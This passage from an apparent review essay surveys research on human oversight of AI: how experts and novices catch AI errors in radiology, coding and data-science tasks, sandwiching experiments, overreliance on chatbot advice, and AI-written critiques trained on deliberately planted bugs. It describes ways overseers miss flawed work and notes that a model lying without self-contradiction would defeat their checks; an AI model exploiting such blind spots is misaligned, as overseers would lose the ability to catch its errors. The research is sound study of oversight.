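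An invented example shows how both can be true. A novice who gets 60 answers out of 100 right works with an AI that gets 90, and together they get 80. The novice has gained 20 points, but the AI would have scored ten points higher alone. An expert who gets 90 right works with an AI that gets 60, and together they get 92. The expert has gained only two points, but the pair scores higher than either would alone. The weaker evaluator therefore improves more, even though adding them to the AI makes the result worse.

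In the newer analysis, the AI systems outperformed people by a significant margin in decision tasks, but the two were closer in creation tasks. Part of the apparent effect of task type may therefore come from how strong the AI was. If so, making oversight more like creation by asking evaluators to write assessments instead of giving verdicts might not help much once the AI also writes better assessments than they do.

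The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis were published between 2020 and 2023, and most predate the wide use of chatbots. The consultant and Kenyan studies appeared in journals in 2026 but tested GPT-4 as it was in 2023. Current models are far stronger and can easily do some tasks that GPT-4 could not, so the size of the losses in these studies is out of date. The general pattern has held up better, since *AutoAnalysis* also finds it. As models get stronger, more people are in the position of the novice in the example, who has more to gain from help and less to add to the AI's answer.

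In the update, pairs gained more over both the person alone and the better partner when the person and the AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly recommends that research teams establish which partner is better at each task, and when the two should form independent judgements before comparing them. Gains over the person alone in the update were also larger when the AI gave explanations. Crowd workers gained less from AI help than other participants, which is discouraging for oversight because developers hire crowd workers for much of their rating. These comparisons are between studies that differ in many other ways, so the crowd workers may have had harder tasks or worse tools.

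## Doctors and data scientists: does expertise help people catch AI errors?

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on this question. Researchers can show the same scans to doctors with different amounts of experience, add advice from an AI, and compare the doctors' answers with an agreed diagnosis. They can also plant errors in the advice and measure directly how often doctors correct them.

### Skilled and unskilled readers of scans

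In medical imaging, AI often narrows the gap in average accuracy between junior and senior doctors, as it narrows performance gaps in office work. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, radiologists used written scan reports to classify deposits in patients' neck arteries. Without AI, junior radiologists agreed with the reference answer 61.75% of the time and senior radiologists 77%. With the better of two language models, they reached 87.75% and 92.25%, so the gap shrank from about 15 points to 4.5. However, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis on lung nodules, reports that studies define "junior" too inconsistently to show who gains more.

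A much larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), analysed how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, sometimes with the AI's estimate available. How much they gained from AI did not depend detectably on their years of experience, specialism or accuracy without it, and those who were better alone were still better with AI.

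Yu and colleagues also show how much a temporary dip in performance can distort such comparisons, which is a concern for the studies of support agents and consultants too. They measured skill on one set of cases and the gain from AI on another. When they used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false link between low skill and larger gains. Grouping readers by seniority, as the artery study did, avoids the problem.

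Bad advice misled the radiologists. When the AI's estimate was within 20 percentage points of the truth, their average error shrank by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error grew by about 17 points. But the second group contained only 371 assessments, compared with more than 176,000 in the first. The overall gain therefore depends almost entirely on cases where the AI was close to right, and is weak evidence about whether skilled readers are better at resisting bad advice.

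Two smaller experiments tested that directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews one by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In the other experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries on 20 scans, with and without an AI that sometimes raised false alarms.

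| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The three groups reading mammograms did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating. In the brain-scan study, the groups did equally well when they worked alone and differed only on the false alarms, so testing them without AI would not have revealed the difference.

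Each group in the brain-scan study had only three readers. The mammogram study used a simulated AI that was wrong on 30% of the later cases, so its percentages do not apply directly to hospital practice. But two other studies also found that less experienced people were more affected by wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong advice reduced the accuracy of student radiographers by 9.6% and of qualified ones by 4.3%. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students were the most likely to follow wrong advice about ear infections.

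Experts can also be too slow to accept good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined how doctors diagnosed a disease of the oesophagus. When the AI's advice was right, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong answer, and experts were more likely to abandon a correct one.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

These experiments mixed wrong and right advice at a fixed rate. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether doctors would notice an AI that was getting worse, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation.

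In fact, the researchers had scripted the advice. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound and its on-screen picture also came from different recordings, to give an extra clue that something had broken.

Physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. In the two middle blocks, the AI was 60% and 50% accurate. The physicians did better than that, so they were overruling some of its errors, but they did worse than they did without advice. The AI was wrong on every item in the last block, so the physicians corrected 58.33% of its errors there, compared with the 50% they would have corrected by guessing.

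Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported noticing a decline.

Half the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate across the four blocks, even when the sound and picture did not match. Tiredness and harder recordings are therefore unlikely to explain why their final answers got worse. But their confidence in their first answers fell, and did so before their trust in the AI fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the system's reported 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

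Neither work experience nor self-rated skill changed the results. This is limited evidence that expertise doesn't help, because only 11 participants were experienced physicians and few worked in cardiology. The study might have detected a difference as large as the one in the mammogram study, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

### A hidden flaw in finished work

In these medical tasks, the evaluator checked a single answer, but an AI agent can return a long piece of work in which one early mistake makes everything after it wrong. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work through such a case while thinking aloud. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. The researchers used survey answers to class eight of the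 20 as experts in data science and 12 as novices.

Every participant had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using GitHub Copilot as an agent that could write and run the code. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions included this fact. In the researchers' trials, the agent invented a label for who had left from some of the columns, then used the same columns to predict it. The model seemed to be at least 90% accurate, but it was only recovering the rule the agent had used to make the label. Data scientists call this kind of mistake label leakage.

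People who delegated more finished more of the task but understood less of the result. The nine who pasted the instructions into the agent completed 82% of the required work on average and scored 51% for validity, meaning how sound the analysis was. The five who explored the data and broke the task into steps, four of them experts, completed only 18% but scored 65%. Ma and colleagues write that heavy delegators were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the differences in validity could be due to chance.

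Experts scrutinised the agent more than novices did. All four people who steered its method and challenged its output were experts, while one novice kept reading and said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Expertise did not guarantee scrutiny, though. Three of the eight experts scored zero on questions about their own analysis, and one of them had handed the work to three sub-agents and run out of time to review it.

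Of the 15 people who built a working model, 11 had label leakage in it, and none of the 11 noticed. Seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts made this mistake, so the two groups would have had the same failure rate if one more novice had avoided it. The study shows that professionals with relevant knowledge can miss a serious flaw when they don't look for it. It cannot measure how much expertise helps, because it had only 20 participants, who rated their own expertise and all did one task at one company. The original hiring exercise allowed several days, so people with more time might have caught more.

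Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a clearer difference among 36 programmers. Each used a coding agent on six small tasks, two of which contained a "silent" defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39.1% and beginners 16.7%. With only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, the exact rates are uncertain, but the trend was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which counts somewhat against Anand and Idan's suggestion that skill with the tool matters more than knowledge of the subject.

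The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Time was a better guide, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the overseer's ability. Label leakage and silent defects are hard to detect because the work looks finished and shows the usual signs of success.

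### Making people answer first

If experts miss errors because they accept advice too quickly, cognitive forcing might help. It interrupts that acceptance, for instance by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

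The best evidence that making people think before they take AI advice helps them catch its errors comes from non-experts. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 online participants to choose which ingredient of a meal to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. On the items where it was wrong, people without AI chose correctly 49% of the time, while people who saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation did so 8% of the time. This rose to 27% when people had to answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it, which reversed nearly half of the drop.

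Yet their overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since they did better where the AI was wrong, they must have done worse where it was right, and the published averages imply a drop there from about 72% to 67%. Users also often find the most effective forms of forcing frustrating.

Forcing physicians to answer before seeing the AI's advice did not help in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, where the advice was always wrong, physicians who answered first ended with 52.08% right, against 64.58% for those who saw the advice first. The gap is a little under two standard errors, so it could be chance, but it is in the wrong direction. There were only two options, so any physician who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one.

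Fogliato and colleagues saw almost the opposite behaviour in *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who diagnosed first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's. On findings with the most reliable reference answers, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for radiologists who saw its advice from the start. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Both differences are small for a study with so few participants. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

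Answering first makes people form their own judgement, but they can still abandon it or cling to it too firmly. The heart-sound physicians would have done better in the last three blocks if they had kept their first answers. An organisation could protect first answers with a rule, much like the routing described earlier. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a human tiebreaker settles any disagreement. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this beat giving people AI advice with explanations, except when people were no more accurate than a coin flip, as a novice judging a much stronger AI might be.

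### Replacing experts with assisted novices

Experts usually correct a larger share of AI errors than novices do. The mammogram, brain-scan and programming studies all found this, with wide gaps between the most and least experienced people. The heart-sound trial found no advantage for experts but included few experienced physicians, and the data-science study was too small to show whether expertise helps.

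The mammogram figures show how easily an organisation could overlook the difference. Suppose the AI were right on 950 of 1,000 cases and each group of readers were as accurate as in the table. Very experienced readers would get about 80% of all cases right and inexperienced readers about 77%, so replacing one group with the other would seem to make little difference. But the very experienced readers would correct 23 of the AI's 50 errors, and the inexperienced readers only ten. To see the loss, an organisation would have to plant errors in the AI's output and score people on those items alone.

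Both groups might correct an even smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In the programming study, people fixed half of the silent defects they encountered right after a task where the agent visibly failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one in 11. Those figures come from small groups, but they suggest vigilance can fade quickly.

Relying on experts would not be enough either. In the same example, they would correct 23 of the AI's wrong answers but overturn about 168 of its right ones, so they would be less accurate than someone who accepted every suggestion, which would give 95% accuracy. Their higher correction rate is valuable if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, or if they review only the doubtful cases.

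The way Ma and colleagues graded their participants' work offers some hope for assisted novices. A language model drafted the scores, and two researchers with data-science expertise checked them against a list of specific faults, including label leakage. The model sometimes missed the leakage, and the researchers corrected its scores. Unlike the participants, the researchers knew which fault to look for. If experts help partly by knowing where to look, an assistant might be able to give novices the same help, unless it misses the same faults as the AI being judged.

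## Non-experts questioning an unreliable chatbot

An evaluator who does not know where to look for faults can ask the model. Several experiments have tested this by having people without the relevant expertise question a chatbot, or read its reasoning, and then decide whether to believe its answer. The chatbot is both the assistant and the AI being judged, so it has the same blind spots in both roles.

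### Sandwiching

To test such help, researchers need questions that they can mark but their participants cannot answer. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a design called "sandwiching", in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The non-experts know less than the model, and the experts do the task better than the model does when someone simply asks it. The non-experts try to get expert-level results out of the model by any method they like, but without help from experts or anything experts have written. The experts only check the results at the end.

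Bowman and colleagues illustrate the idea with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, but also on a great deal of outdated research and uninformed discussion. People with no medical training must try to get only sound advice from it, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with sensible reasons, though this could fail.

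The non-experts stand in for everyone who may one day have to supervise a model that outperforms the best specialists. The ban on expert input matters because a method that needs a doctor's correction partway through would be useless once the model knew more than the doctors.

### Exam questions and short stories

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues tested a relaxed version of this design on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, from the MMLU benchmark, came largely from practice papers for school, university and professional exams. The other, from the QuALITY benchmark, asked about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading one properly takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes.

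Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions while talking to a chatbot that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and another 100 without it. In each group, one person scored far higher without the chatbot than the others did (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories) and also beat the model. The researchers excluded these two people because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, but excluding them also made it harder to see cases where help fails.

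| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The best prompting method had the model reason through each question 20 times and kept the reasoning that a separate model scored highest. People with the chatbot still scored about ten points higher than this method on both sets, so they met the bars for both added value and improvement. They also closed more than half of the gap between unaided people and experts.

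The researchers did not split these results by whether the model was right, but the totals imply a minimum correction rate. Even if people had kept every right answer that the best-prompted model gave, they would have had to correct about 28% of its errors on the exam questions and 30% on the stories to reach their overall accuracy. These minimums are rough because the model answered the full question sets and people answered only a sample.

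Participants said that on the exam questions, they learned to trust the chatbot on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not bias them. They also put each option to the chatbot as a separate true-or-false question, wiping its memory in between, to see whether it contradicted itself. On the stories, they found it most useful to ask for a quotation, which they could then look for in the text.

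The participants' confidence rose from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the stories. On average, this was close to their accuracy, but when the four people's combined vote on an exam question was as confident as the scale allowed, it was still wrong 19% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false claims because the claims sounded plausible and people had little means of checking them. The researchers concluded that the method was not strong enough for high-stakes use.

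The experiment was also easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. Someone supervising a model on questions nobody can answer would not get that feedback. The feedback may have made little difference here, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

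### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

The participants credited their questioning, but more questioning was associated with lower accuracy. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues counted the messages in the transcripts of the 2022 experiment. On the exam questions, people who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and people who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. Those who sent more than one message were less likely to be right than those who sent one or none, and accuracy was highest when people had not consulted the chatbot at all. Resetting the conversation, which was supposed to expose contradictions, was also associated with lower accuracy. The same patterns appeared in a replication Bowman's team ran with a stronger model.

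Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may often have answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. In an invented example, a person faces 100 questions with four options each. They know 40 of the answers and guess on the other 60, getting 15 of those right by luck, for a total of 55. A weak model gets 60% right on both groups of questions. If the person keeps the 40 answers they know and accepts the model's on the other 60, they get 76 right, more than either would alone. With a stronger model that knows everything the person knows and more, this approach does no better than accepting all of the model's answers.

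| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right on the 40 questions the person knows | 24 | 40 |
| Model right on the other 60 | 36 | 50 |
| Person alone | 55 | 55 |
| Model alone | 60 | 90 |
| Person using the rule | 76 | 90 |
| Model's errors corrected | 16 of 40 | 0 of 10 |

With the weak model, the person scores 76, well above what either would score alone and very close to the real result on the exam questions. They correct 40% of the model's errors without judging anything the model says. They give their own answer when they know it and otherwise accept the model's, so the choice between the two depends on the person's confidence.

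The rule beats the model only by the number of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. With the strong model that number is zero, because all ten remaining errors are on questions where the person has no basis for judging the answer. The person accepts all ten, so the rule does no better than accepting every answer. If the person is also mistaken about two of the 40 answers they think they know, the score falls to 88, which is worse than the model alone. The rule therefore fails the durability bar.

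The message counts are consistent with people using this rule but do not prove that they did. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so a person who cross-examined the model skilfully might produce the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the rule may explain some of the gain.

People's own knowledge also does a poor job of explaining the results on the story questions. The time limit kept people from reading enough to know many of the answers themselves, yet the lead that a person and the chatbot together had over the model alone was just as large. The number of messages had no relationship with accuracy. Questioning the chatbot may have helped because people could look up its quotations in a text it had not written. This part of the 2022 result is more encouraging for oversight, at least where the evaluator has a trustworthy source to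 check against.

### Talking to a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues studied what questioning a chatbot achieves when people know little about the subject themselves. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a first guess, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then gave a final answer as a probability. They could not search the internet. The researchers told them that the assistant was usually but not always right, and passed on the tricks that had seemed to work in 2022.

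The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand, and they gave each person four questions, of which the model had answered exactly three correctly. Accepting all of its original answers would therefore score 75%. People's first guesses were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time, a clear improvement but significantly below the model's own 75%.

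People reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions where the model's original answer was wrong. This figure and their overall accuracy give a rough estimate of how they did on the rest.

| | Model right (576 answers) | Model wrong (192 answers) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person after questioning the model | about 82% | 37.5% | 71% |
| Accepting the model's original answer | 100% | 0% | 75% |

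They corrected 72 errors but overturned about 103 right answers. With two options, a coin would have corrected half of the errors.

Even the 37.5% overstates how well people judged the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations that ended in a correction. In 20 of them, the model had changed its mind and supported the right answer during the chat, so the person only had to agree. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, an outside source or no useful information. In the remaining 40, which account for 21% of the model's errors, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. Spotting contradictions takes skill, but it would fail against a model that was consistently wrong, or one that could lie without contradicting itself.

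Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This very short form of debate between AI systems was meant to stop people from settling on one answer too early. These participants scored 73%, against 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, however, they were right significantly more often than the others, and there was no sign of a matching loss when it was right. They also moved less towards the model's answer overall. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but it is the only result in the experiment that suggests a way to catch more errors.

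The shorter version of *Confirmation bias*, published in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, covers the whole experiment in a few lines as "preliminary" work. It reports the overall scores with and without the arguments but omits the gain on the model's errors. The extended version, from 2025, attributes the arguments to GPT-4 in one passage but to GPT-3.5, the model that people talked to, in the appendix.

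An unusual financial incentive made no detectable difference in this experiment. Half of the participants knew that they could earn £6 if an AI that imitated their way of questioning became at least ten points more accurate on other questions, but nobody managed it. Because the bonus rewarded a teachable method, the result is little evidence of what would happen if evaluators were paid for being right.

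### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Perhaps these people needed more time and a way to check the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues provided both in their main experiment. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions each, on much the same subjects, over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and then gave a final estimate. They could not use any other AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, again 75%, but participants knew only that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

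GPT-4 also gave half of them six questions to research. For the claim that a Lojban sentence meant "I could do nothing but cry", for example, it suggested looking up the exact meaning of the two verbs that differed between the options. Such questions might let a novice look where an expert would.

The guidance did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. Where GPT-4 was wrong, the guidance made no significant difference to accuracy. Since both groups scored so close to GPT-4, they must have lost about as much accuracy by rejecting its right answers as they gained by correcting its errors. For instance, if people without guidance corrected a fifth of the errors, they must also have rejected about 8% of the right answers.

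The researchers also tracked how much probability people gave to GPT-4's answer at each stage. Reading the answer raised that probability, and researching the question raised it again on average, **even when the answer was wrong**. This happened in both groups, though people moved further towards right answers than towards wrong ones.

Research should have lowered participants' average confidence in the wrong answers, provided that searching helps at all to distinguish right answers from wrong ones and that people weigh the results properly. Only 12 of the answers were wrong, so online sources may have been unusually misleading on some of them. The participants' explanations, added in the conference version, suggest a simpler cause. One participant had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took this to mean that the AI was right. That would be a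 fair inference after a thorough search by someone who knew the field, but failing to find an objection after 20 minutes in an unfamiliar area of law is very weak evidence that an answer is right.

The guidance was also weak. For each question that GPT-4 had got wrong, an expert judged which of its six suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. On average only 39% were, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Every list contained at least one useful suggestion, but participants had no way of knowing which suggestions were useful. The guidance made people more sceptical of GPT-4's correct answers, which they moved towards less than other participants did, but they moved just as far towards its wrong answers.

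The experiment ran in two waves. In the first, with 67 people, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse than those without (72% against 74%). For the second, with 39 people, the researchers added a $15 bonus for each right answer and allowed more time for research, and the disadvantage disappeared. The bonus may not explain the change, because the second wave was small and several things had changed at once. People's confidence in wrong answers still rose after research.

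A further ten people answered the same questions by searching the web, without seeing GPT-4's answer. They were right 73% of the time, the same as everyone else. The group was tiny and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, but the result gives no sign that GPT-4's answer improved on what people could find for themselves.

Individual scores varied far more in this group, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 among people who saw the AI's answer. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with AI, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them. This looks like the levelling effect without the rise in the average. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have moved nearly everyone's score towards the AI's own 75%, which helped the weakest researchers and may have lowered the scores of the strongest.

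The conference version of *Confirmation bias* draws more cautious conclusions than the extended one. It limits the null results to the two simple methods tested and adds that they "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". Expert judges might also have found the checking easier. Both versions recommend that future studies compare any new method with open consultancy, in which people are simply shown the model's chosen answer and its argument. This is sensible, because a method that does no better than open consultancy adds nothing to the model's own explanation.

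### Giving up "I don't know"

People in these experiments had to lean towards one answer or, at best, leave a slider in the middle. An evaluator at work can often say that they cannot tell, which is more useful because the organisation can then send the item to an expert or leave it out of the training data. An evaluator who follows the rule of deferring when unsure hides this information, because they approve every item they cannot judge.

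Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested how readily people do this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives. They could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. **The researchers designed the questions so that this advice was almost always wrong**, by picking details that people seldom write about online and that the model therefore tended to make up.

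In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a repeat with stored answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In three further experiments, half of the participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
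|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request, money explained once | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, no money (repeat) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, reminder at each question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice always shown, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice always shown, reminder at each question | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

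Without money at stake, people with AI answered nearly everything and were right about a third as often as people without it. They also gave fewer right answers in total, so some of them must have over-relied on the AI, dropping answers they would have got right alone. The researchers measured confidence only in the first of the three experiments with money, where it averaged 76 out of 100 for people with AI and 30 for people without it.

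Financial incentives raised the accuracy of people with AI in every experiment, but never to the level of people without it. They also made people consult the AI less often when they had the choice and, when combined with reminders at each question, brought back a few refusals. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected incentives to encourage refusals less among people with AI than among people without it, but found no evidence of that.

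The effect on confidence may explain why so few refusals came back. Because a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, answering was worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure. People with AI and money at stake were on average 74% sure, so answering made sense given their confidence. Based on the reported rates, they lost about six cents a question, while people without AI lost about one. A penalty for errors can make people decline to answer when they have doubts, but it has much less effect when the advice has already removed those doubts.

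The participants did not know that the AI was wrong, and if chatbots had usually given them good answers, trusting this one was not foolish. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that nobody could be delegating sensibly to a tool that is nearly always wrong. Stronger models that the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often got the same questions right, except for the hardest. The experiments therefore cannot show how often AI misleads people in general, and the researchers say that nobody has tested whether refusals fall as far when the advice is mostly right.

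For oversight, though, it matters more whether people could tell that their trust had failed than whether it was reasonable. Even after six wrong answers in a row, hardly any of them said that they did not know. An evaluator judging a much better model would have even more reason to trust it, and would see fewer wrong answers that might teach them caution. One simple safeguard would be to record whether people can answer before they see the AI's advice, as in the experiments on answering first, so that their doubts are on record even if the AI then persuades them.

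## Reviewers helped by AI-written critiques

The questions GPT-4 gave novices to research showed them where to look, but not what was wrong. A critique is more direct because a model lists possible flaws in an output, and the evaluator decides which are real.

### Confirming a flaw instead of finding it

Critiques may help evaluators because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) gives the example of software, where checking a reported bug takes less work than looking for one. If this holds generally, an AI critic could make a weak evaluator competent.

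*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example of how an AI-written critique can help a reviewer. ChatGPT had written a function meant to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT, a critic model that OpenAI built from GPT-4, wrote that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. A reviewer who missed this can confirm it in seconds, because the path of a folder called "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir".

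Other critiques are harder to confirm. McAleese and colleagues also print CriticGPT's comments on an encryption program and note that at least one describes a bug that does not exist. One comment is about a choice between two similarly named code libraries, and another is about a missing check on whether a message has been altered. A programmer who knows little about encryption would struggle to tell which to believe.

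People who trust a critic too much reject sound work when the critic objects to it, whereas people who trust an AI's answer too much accept its mistakes. An evaluator who believed a critic that objected to everything would have a correction rate of 100% but would be useless, because they would also reject all sound work. A test of critiques therefore has to count false objections as well as the real flaws found.

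### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first substantial test. They trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the useful critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

Paid labellers then listed every flaw they could find in summaries of longer texts (roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words). Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt with a click and edit. Those with critiques listed about 50% more flaws. On summaries written by the model, they found at least one flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% for labellers working alone.

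Most of the extra flaws were minor, and labellers would also have listed more if they had just copied the model's suggestions. To check for this, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. Critiques therefore helped them find about a quarter of the planted flaws they would otherwise have missed, but they still missed more than half of all the planted flaws.

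The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of objections valid when labellers worked unaided and 71% when they had AI-written critiques. Labellers with critiques made more objections, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and these figures imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

This result meets the improvement bar, but the experiment could not test added value because it had no condition in which the model's critiques were used alone. The capability gap was also small, since labellers needed ten minutes at most and Saunders and colleagues say the task was not very hard for people.

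### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

A critique can only help with flaws that the model describes. To see how much the model leaves out, Saunders and colleagues had it write two summaries of the same text, then picked the better one in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw. The second used the model's written critiques, with a person judging whether they were valid and how serious the flaws were.

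Choosing summaries by the model's bare estimate worked better than choosing them by its critiques, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The model seemed to detect some flaws that it did not explain. This is a problem for oversight because an evaluator cannot check a bare estimate. On simpler test tasks, critiques worked better than estimates for addition and reading questions but worse for logic puzzles.

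The gap may not consist entirely of unspoken knowledge about flaws. Saunders and colleagues note that a model could recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this person tends to make mistakes. McAleese and colleagues later found cases where critics caught bugs that other models missed. They had trained these other models to estimate whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. On the tenth of cases where the largest of them was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

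### Training a critic on planted bugs

CriticGPT's training began with contractors adding subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and describing each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

The same contractors then compared several critiques of the sabotaged code. They rated whether each one mentioned the planted bug, missed anything serious, or contained trivial complaints or invented problems. The researchers trained a reward model on the contractors' overall rankings and used it to score CriticGPT's critiques during RLHF.

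Finally, the researchers added a search step. For each program, CriticGPT produced 28 candidate critiques, and the search chose the one with the best combination of reward score and number of passages criticised. The chosen critiques were longer when the search gave more weight to the number of passages.

Planting the bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Without a known bug, they often disagreed about which critique was better and could not easily see what a critique had missed. In automated tests, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

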